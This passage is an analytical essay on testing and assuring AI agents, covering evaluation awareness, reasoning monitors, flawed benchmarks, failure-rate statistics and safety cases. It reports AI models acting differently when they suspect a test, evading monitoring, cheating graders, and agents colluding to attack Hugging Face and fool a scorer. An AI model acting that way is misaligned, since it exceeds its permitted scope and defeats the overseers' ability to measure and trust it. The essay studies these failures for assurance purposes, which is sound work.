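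Bad test results may also fail to show how a system behaves in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, these runs are much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. Mistaking real use for a test is therefore a separate danger, and tests alone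 may never reveal it.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Car regulators have dealt with software that detected when a car was being tested. In a laboratory emissions test, a car sits on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", software that detected tests from signs including steering position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

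Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen that had passed in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit on the road. After the scandal broke, the agency told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions likely to occur in normal driving, but would not say what the extra tests would be. The European Union had already been preparing on-road tests, and from 2017 it required them for approving new models.

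The remedy relied on old principles. Regulators measured behaviour in real use with equipment that the car didn't control, and made the tests harder to predict. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real coding work closely resembles the drive on ordinary roads, and OpenAI has started to track the gap. This supports extending existing practice.

But Volkswagen's engineers had written the switch, so investigators could look for it in the code, the company could remove it, and courts could punish the people responsible. A language model can acquire a similar switch without anyone intending it. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed, automatically graded tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version, refusing,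 for example, to help with a terrorist plot. Yet it could be made to misbehave in such cases too if the prompt mentioned grading and the grader was visible.

Here the cue made the model behave worse, the opposite of Volkswagen's switch, and engineers had no line of code to find or delete. A test for cheating on graded tasks would have caught this behaviour, but the model might have passed an ordinary safety test. Volkswagen's cars also did not get better at spotting tests by themselves, whereas a new generation of language models may recognise a test that the previous one took to be real. Engineers therefore have to keep checking whether the test still works.

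### Making tests more like real use

Building a test from real work can make it more realistic. To test Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce that turn. Another language model simulated the tools' replies. A monitor looked for misbehaviour and found serious problems in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

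OpenAI checked how realistic the simulated runs were by showing GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated run alongside the original and asking which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulations were therefore fairly convincing, though a more capable model might find differences that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. But Astra mentioned a test far more often in the simulated runs than the original models had in the real ones. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious problems than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the models may have recognized some of the remaining tasks as tests without writing it down.

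Some evidence also suggests that such simulations predict real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model came out. Simulation predicted the new rate better than assuming the old rate would continue in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare them. The number of cases is small, but comparing predictions with what happened later is the right way to evaluate a testing method.

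The method needs records of real use, but user conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them. Developers therefore tend to control the most realistic tests, which is a problem for anyone who wants independent testers. The tests also have to keep becoming more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as one source of evidence alongside monitoring and adversarial audits, in which other AI agents search for failures. Fixed tests remain useful for comparing models and finding known problems, provided that the models being compared don't differ much in how they interpret the test.

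### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals why it did something. If the household agent turns down an expensive tariff and writes in its notes that "this looks like a test of whether I overspend", the family learns that it suspected a test, which the decision alone would not have shown.

A model's remark that it is being tested doesn't prove that recognising the test caused its behaviour. OpenAI uses a monitor to pick out runs in which a model seems to have acted on its reasoning about how it will be graded or watched, but accepts that the monitor's judgement doesn't establish causation. Runs in which the model says nothing about being tested are even harder to interpret.

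The evidence is also getting weaker. OpenAI measured how well a second model could work out what Astra had done from its reasoning, its actions, or both. Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out information the monitor needed. Its reasoning and actions together were also less informative than Sol's, although its actions alone were more informative. Astra was also better able to control what its reasoning contained, and in some tests it evaded monitoring when researchers instructed it to.

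OpenAI stresses that most of the evasion appeared only under such instructions, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. But evasion could affect the second claim, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding work by judging the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the fall from 73 serious problems to 34 could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor failed to detect. There is no evidence that this accounts for the whole fall, and Astra also did better on tests that scored its actions.

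OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that don't depend on written reasoning. Written reasoning is most useful for verification when it reveals a fault. Reasoning that shows no fault is much weaker evidence, and it becomes weaker still if developers select new versions partly for showing none, because a version that writes less may then pass more easily than one that behaves better.

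### Examining what happens inside

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This is the closest equivalent to examining Volkswagen's software, although the parts of a model aren't labeled.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that six open-weights models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, recognize when they are being tested. It used linear probes, which are simple formulas that calculate a score from a model's internal activity, and trained them to score prompts from tests higher than prompts from ordinary use. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. This means it would score a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

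So the models do represent a difference between tests and use, but a probe at the bottom of that range would make many mistakes. If there were equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.7 would correspond to labelling only about 64% of prompts correctly. Such a probe might help researchers compare how realistic two sets of tests are, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model recognised one particular test.

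*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) points out that a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Similarly, a model can recognise a test without acting on it. To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model behaves differently.

In Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. According to the system card passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, and the effects on other evaluations were limited. *Evaluation Awareness* describes much the same pattern in a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

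Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests because the signs of a test make it more cautious. Or reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how it detects misuse in any setting, so suppressing that reasoning weakens a safeguard that would also have worked in real use. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The suppression was also incomplete, since it reduced what the model wrote about tests more reliably than its unwritten recognition of them.

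Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently in the same situation, their behaviour depends on pleasing the grader, even if the original model's answers all looked right. A developer could use this method to check a candidate model before accepting it, without having to build a test that the model can't recognise. But the altered copies differ from the model the developer plans to release, so someone still has to show that the results apply to the original.

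## Whether an agent's decisions can be specified and its rare failures measured

Even if a system can't recognise a test, the test is useless unless somebody can tell whether the system passed. The means of telling is called a test oracle, and some jobs allow a much better one than others. Engineers also need enough test runs to see rare failures.

### A million checks on a translated program

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. Until this year it consisted mostly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May. Up to about 64 agents worked at a time, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's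 Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner read a lot of the new code, but the change added about a million lines, so he relied heavily on Bun's existing tests. These check what Bun does and don't depend on the language it is written in. On one platform they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were running. He reports that none had been skipped or deleted. Other agents also compared the translation with the original program and looked for reasons to reject it.

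This is about as good as a test oracle can be, and the agents needed one. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with stubs that did nothing. The stubs technically satisfied the instruction, but a program full of them would fail its tests.

At least 19 new faults still got through, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests did not catch this, but real projects hit the limit. One test also wrongly failed the Rust version. It required Bun to report an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully.

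Most of this is Sumner's own account, but Willison (2026) confirmed that the port is in use. He searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust files.

### What a shop can specify about a complaint

Suppose a shop tells an agent to "handle this customer's complaint" about a kettle with a 12-month guarantee that broke after 14 months. The agent could refuse to help, offer a repair, refund half the price or send a new kettle. The shop has no older program to compare the agent with, and two experienced managers might disagree about what to do. The shop might not know for a year whether the customer came back. Nobody has a complete oracle for this job, meaning a way to tell whether any given response is right.

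The shop can still specify quite a lot:

- Forbidden actions: the agent must never refund a card other than the one the customer used, or reveal another customer's address.
- Limits of authority: the agent may refund up to £50 per complaint and £2,000 per day. A manager has to approve anything more.
- Properties of the path: the agent must look up an order before refunding it, and may tell a customer that a refund is on its way only if the payment system shows one.

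Rules about an agent's sequence of steps can be as precise as the limits on a heating setting. For example, a rule can require that for every refund at step t, the agent looked up the same order at some step s < t. An ordinary program can check this without evaluating whether the refund was a good idea.

Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which compares two runs without requiring them to know the right answer to either. If two complaints differ only in the customer's name, and the agent offers Mr Smith a new kettle but refuses Mr Khan one, at least one decision is probably wrong.

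Sumner needed rules of this kind even with his million checks. Early on, agents ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, some tests used so much of the computer's capacity that asking the agents to limit themselves was not enough. He had the operating system cap their memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

Even together, these rules form only a partial oracle, which can show that a decision was wrong but not that it was right. An agent that politely refused every complaint would break none of them. The shop therefore needs people to judge a sample of decisions and should check how often they agree with each other. If two managers agree on only 80% of complaints, an agent that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be as good as the other manager.

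### Written tests that were wrong

Automated tests for coding tasks are often wrong, even though such tasks ought to be easy to specify. SWE-bench Verified contains the 500 coding problems that passed the screening mentioned in the section on who controls the tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

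The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task was to add support for type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it expects, to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three bugs.

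A model could still pass such tests if it had seen the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not explicitly specify. A good programmer who had never seen the answer would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the benchmark. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers using AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. The groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI-assisted reviewers in 4.1%.

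By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving only the sound tasks would give a score of at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks.

The tests failed partly because people were using them for a new purpose. Programmers had written them to check one change to one project, not to accept every correct solution. Bun's tests suited their purpose better because the agents were supposed to reproduce an existing program in detail.

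### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the shop has a perfect oracle for one serious failure, sending a refund to the wrong card. It tests the agent on 300 complaints and finds no such failure. The agent may still send refunds to the wrong card in real use, and a short calculation shows how often it might.

Let p be the chance of failure in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes it less than 5%. The highest failure rate we can't rule out therefore satisfies

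(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent that completes 300 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. If it handles 10,000 complaints a day, that rate would mean 100 refunds a day to the wrong card. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but this test can't show that.

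| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Fixing the fault creates a new version, so strictly speaking the developers have to start counting again from zero. This is a serious problem for self-modification. If the agent changes itself every day, the shop needs 30,000 clean test runs a day to keep the bound at 0.01%, three times as many as the agent's real cases.

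### When almost no failures are acceptable

For some systems, one failure in 10,000 is far too many. In the early 1990s, critical systems on civil aircraft were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software met such requirements.

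They assumed that the failure rate stays constant and that the observer starts with no strong opinion about it. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

So 1,000 hours without a failure gives only an even chance of another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require testing the software for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

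Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time then expected before the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Another researcher found that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

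Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it, so the authors considered what other evidence could add:

- A record of success: suppose a development method has produced n products and all of them met the requirement. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure, and that assumes the next product is similar to the others.
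- Proof: in 1993 the authors thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem yet. The verified cryptographic code in web browsers may now be one.
- Small changes to a trusted design: these help if the parts interact in simple ways. In some large programs, however, fixes eventually become as likely to make things worse as better.

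Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough. In one of the paper's examples, an observer watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To conclude this, the observer must have put the chance at almost 46% before the test started, so very little of the confidence came from the test.

It is often better to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate protection. The shop's £50 limit works the same way, because even a badly mistaken refund can't cost more than that.

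Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They thought its basic message still held, but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Much cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt could now be whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy. The SWE-bench audits give good reason for that doubt, because running a faulty test a million times would not reveal the fault.

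None of this rules out useful agents. A shop may well accept one failure in 10,000, and 30,000 test runs at a minute each take only 500 hours of computer time.

### Why agents are harder to count

The same 30,000 runs would take 82 years if each task took the agent a day. A developer could run 1,000 copies at once and finish in a month, but would have to pay for them and find a way to judge 30,000 long pieces of work.

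The shop's 300 complaints count as only 300 trials, even if each took 40 steps, for a total of 12,000 clean steps, because the steps in one task depend on each other. An agent that misreads the order at step 2 may then do everything else correctly for the wrong customer.

Runs can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 complaints are 30 basic complaints, each worded ten ways, and the agent treats all ten wordings the same. The shop then has 30 independent runs, and the failure rate could be almost 10%.

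The calculation also holds only if real complaints resemble the test ones. The shop will change its returns policy, the payment company will update its software, and some customers will learn which stories get a refund. A clean record from March may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent performs in December, even if nobody has changed it.

METR has run into several of these problems in measuring how long a task an agent can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Even if an agent completed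 all five, its failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45%. (For so few runs, we have to solve the equation exactly, because 3/n is too rough.)

The difficulty of judging results can matter even more than the shortage of tasks. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
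| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, and only the oracle differs.

It is also uncertain how long the tasks take people. In March, METR suggested that correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. A METR staff note from January 2026 puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. A good result on code is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent can click through a shop's returns website.

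A 50% success rate falls far short of the shop's target of at most one failure in 10,000. METR designed the time horizon to track capabilities, and using it to measure reliability would be a mistake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Some went outside their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate.

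Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

A faulty specification contributed to this. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the people who wrote the test hadn't realised that some of the flaws couldn't be exploited in the required way. But the rule the agents broke, "Attack nothing outside the test", was easy to write down. Agents that joined the attack had recognised that it was out of scope, so the rule also needed enforcement. A score for completed tasks would not have measured this behaviour.

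The incident also shows how badly the rule of three can fail. Suppose an earlier test of 10,000 agents that really were isolated had found none that attacked an outsider. The rule would put the failure rate at no more than 3 in 10,000, so we would expect fewer than one attacker among 1,200 agents. In the incident there were about 700 attackers, because hundreds of agents could use what one of them found out.

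The investigators had six days at OpenAI and a lot of material, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity they were investigating. They studied one unusual set of agents that OpenAI had asked to break into software, so we can't infer from their findings how often a shop's agent would do anything similar.

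### What is new in kind

Most of these difficulties are older than agents. Doctors and managers have always made decisions that nobody could mark as simply right or wrong, programmers have always written faulty tests, and the rule of three applies to light bulbs as well as to agents. Agents make these problems more severe because more of their work lacks a complete oracle, each trial can take much longer, and the agent and its surroundings change more often. Engineers can still use familiar responses, such as limiting the agent's authority, checking the tests and running more trials.

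Failures that happen together are not new either. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without discussing the program with each other. But it is hard to find a precedent in reliability testing for trials in which the agents contact each other, share what they have learned and cooperate to defeat the scorer. Of the difficulties discussed here, this one is the most likely to be new in kind. Security engineers know some useful precautions from long experience with people who conspire, but the formulas above no longer hold if the runs can affect one another.

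Engineers can try to make the runs independent again by enforcing the isolation properly. If the agents have to work together, engineers can treat the whole group as one system and count each group as one run. At one group a day, 300 clean runs would take about ten months, and the daily chance of a disaster could still be as high as 1%.

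## What counts as enough without full understanding

Nobody fully understands a modern AI agent, so people have to decide whether to use one without full understanding. How far they fall short depends on what they are missing. They may lack knowledge of the agent's mechanism (how it produces its behaviour), the ability to predict what it will do, or the ability to check its results. Medicine and mathematics show that people can lack any one of these and still have good reason for confidence.

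### Medicines and proofs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder in trials, and regulators approved it, though nobody is yet certain how it works. The philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in 2019 in arguing that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medical AI. He added that plausible theories about mechanisms have sometimes misled doctors.

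A trial lets doctors predict what a drug such as lithium will do on average, without knowing why. Somebody still has to check that the trial assigned patients at random, that those patients resemble the people who will take the drug, and that the company hasn't left out trials that failed. Doctors also have to watch for side effects too rare to show up in a trial. The results stay useful because lithium doesn't change. An agent that edits itself can change after it is tested, so earlier results may no longer predict what it will do.

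The proof of the four-colour theorem has the opposite gap. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. They knew exactly how their program worked, but no person could follow the whole calculation by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem meant relying partly on an experiment, running the computer, and that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof.

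In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour theorem's proof that a proof assistant could check in full. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the theorem and trust the checker. But a checker is much smaller than the calculation it checks, and mathematicians can reuse it for other theorems.

For mathematics written by AI, we have neither the mechanism nor the prediction, and checking may be all that remains. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then wrote a version of each proof in Lean, a language whose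 checker confirms every step. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many of them with machine-checked proofs.

A reader of one of these proofs needs to check that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, that its definitions are the usual ones, and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom. This can take expertise, but it is far less work than checking every step. A manuscript without a formal proof needs a full expert review. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), when it published a model's attempts at ten research problems.

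Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model tried in August without success. A drug company's published trials would be much weaker evidence if it hid its failed ones, but a checked proof is valid however many failures are hidden. The failures do matter for estimating how often the model succeeds.

Here is how these cases compare with an agent that schedules operations in a hospital and may edit its own scaffold:

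| Case | Do people know the mechanism? | Can they predict the behaviour? | Can they check a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Not fully | On average | Only by comparing groups of patients |
| Four-colour proof | Yes | Yes, the program follows fixed rules | Not by hand |
| AI-written proof in Lean | No | No | Yes, if the formal statement is right |
| Scheduling agent | Scaffold yes, model no | Partly | Fixed rules yes, quality only partly |

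The scheduling agent has no plain yes in any column, so the hospital has to decide how much partial evidence is enough.

### Three standards for the scheduling agent

Suppose this agent matches patients with surgeons, theatres and recovery beds. It proposes to add a tool that predicts how long each operation will take, so it can fit more into a day. Staff can read the tool's code, but they can't foresee everything the agent will do with the predictions.

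The hospital could rely on the agent's track record. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a standard of this kind, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow. On their view, people may trust a result if the process that produced it is reliable. Signs of reliability include a history of success, verification and validation, agreement with other models, and expert judgement.

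If the agent has booked 40,000 operations without a serious mistake, that is good evidence about the agent without the new tool. The hospital could instead count edits. If its acceptance gate has let through 200 edits and none has caused serious trouble, then by the rule of three up to 1.5% of edits could still be seriously faulty, or five or six a year at one edit a day. This assumes that the next edit resembles the earlier ones, which it may not, since an agent looking for improvements will probably find the easy ones first.

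Another standard is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. British law has applied it to employers since the 1970s, and *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that courts had already spent many years working out what the phrase meant in compensation cases. Broadly, the employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose the new tool has a 2% chance each year of causing a harm that the hospital values at £2 million. The expected loss is £40,000 a year, so a check that halves the risk is worth £20,000 a year. The hospital must pay for the check if it costs £10,000. It should probably still pay £30,000, because that is more than the benefit but not grossly more. It would not have to pay £1 million.

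This standard is good at making people take cheap precautions, and several are available for scaffold edits. The hospital can keep the old scaffold ready to restore, and an ordinary program can block double bookings of a theatre. But the calculation needs the 2% figure, which nobody knows. And if the risk is still too high after every practicable precaution, the hospital shouldn't use the tool at all.

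A third standard would require people to understand the mechanism. *Safety Cases*, an unsigned online guide, describes an argument of this type, in which developers understand a finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. The guide treats this as something interpretability research might eventually make possible, so requiring it now would amount to banning language models. A ban may be right where a mistake could be catastrophic. It seems excessive for a scheduling office, which used to rely on a clerk without anyone understanding how the clerk's brain worked.

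The clerk comparison is limited because hospitals have much more experience of how tired or careless people go wrong than of how agents do. Knowing the mechanism also helps people tell when a good record will stop applying. If the tool's code averages each surgeon's past times, staff can see that it will struggle with a surgeon who joined last week. They couldn't learn that from any number of successful bookings for other surgeons. So even now it makes sense to set a weaker requirement, that somebody understand the part that changed well enough to list where it could fail.

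### How to build a safety case

Each of these standards leaves something out, and a safety case gives the hospital a way to put the evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the new tool, the case might contain:

- A claim: with the tool, the agent is acceptably safe for booking operations at this hospital.
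- An argument: the claim holds if the agent never books a theatre or surgeon twice, if urgent patients still have their operations within 24 hours, and if staff can restore the old scaffold within ten minutes.
- Evidence: a proof about the program that blocks double bookings, a replay of past days with the new tool, and a timed drill in which staff restore the old scaffold.
- Doubts: reasons why the evidence might not support the argument, or why the claim might be false. Engineers call these defeaters.

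In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the argument to be deductive, so that if all its parts are true, the claim must be true. The argument above isn't deductive yet because it lacks the claim that double bookings, delays to urgent patients and a slow return to the old scaffold are the only ways the tool could lead to serious harm. That claim needs its own evidence, such as a hazard analysis. Writing it down is useful because people can then challenge it. A theatre nurse might point out that a tighter schedule leaves less time for cleaning between operations, and the case would then need another part.

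Evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. Let c be the claim, ¬c its opposite and e the evidence. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is

[P(e given c) − P(e given ¬c)] / [P(e given c) + P(e given ¬c)]

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the hospital replays last month's bookings and no urgent patient waits too long. A sound tool would pass this test 98% of the time, but last month was quiet, so a faulty one would pass 80% of the time. The measure is 0.18/1.78, or about 0.10, so the result is nearly useless as evidence. If the hospital instead replays the busiest days of the past five years, a sound tool might pass 95% of the time and a faulty one 10%. The measure is then 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81, even though a sound tool is slightly less likely to pass this test.

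Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements, and "low", "medium" and "high" will often do. In their example, an engineer argues that a test oracle is sound because it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, this evidence has no value for the changed ones, unless the engineer knows more about how the oracle and the requirements fit together. Every edit an agent makes to its own code raises the same question of whether earlier tests still count as evidence.

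A good case can at least show which evidence an edit affects. If the agent changes only its prediction tool, for example, the drill for restoring the old scaffold may still count as evidence, but the replay no longer does.

Confidence in an assurance case falls as claims are added. If the argument is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each claim, so twenty claims at 98% each give about 67%. If the claims aren't independent, the doubts add up to at most 20 × 2% = 40%, so confidence is still at least 60%. However, Bloomfield and Rushby cite an examination of 12 proposed ways to calculate confidence in such arguments, all of which could give implausible results. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains their later view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

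### When to stop looking for doubts

People can always raise more doubts, so Bloomfield and Rushby use a test called indefeasibility to decide when to stop. The people making the case must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and be sure that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts may stay open if someone has examined them and consciously accepted them.

For the scheduling tool, the list might look like this:

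- The tool has no records for the new surgeon. The hospital excludes that surgeon's operations from it for six months, which removes the doubt.
- The clocks go back in October, so one hour occurs twice. Staff test that night and find that the tool handles it correctly, so the doubt was mistaken.
- The tool may underestimate rare operations. Staff can't rule this out, but an overrun would delay only non-urgent patients, so the hospital records the doubt and accepts it.

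The hospital can stop there if it has searched properly and found nothing else serious. The test sensibly doesn't require certainty, but it gives no way to measure how thorough a search was, so two careful teams could stop at different points. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) had a similar problem when it applied the method to the misuse of AI for hacking. Its example included the claim that monitoring would detect all novel cyber attacks within a day. The paper had to assume that the remaining doubt about this claim was minor, and it noted that practitioners have to choose their own thresholds.

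A self-editing agent makes the search for credible doubts harder to finish, because each edit can introduce doubts that nobody had reason to consider before. Credible doubts can also be overlooked when a model doesn't modify itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

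### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 student programs, thinks safety cases are a bad basis for certifying anything because there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is (*Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, slides). Confirmation bias will lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret what they find as support. Leveson also wrote that there was almost no evidence that safety cases work, and examined their use in regulation at greater length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

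Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board. According to the official inquiry, the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years. That track record had discouraged people from looking for the fault. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes the inquiry's description of the result, a "culture of paper safety".

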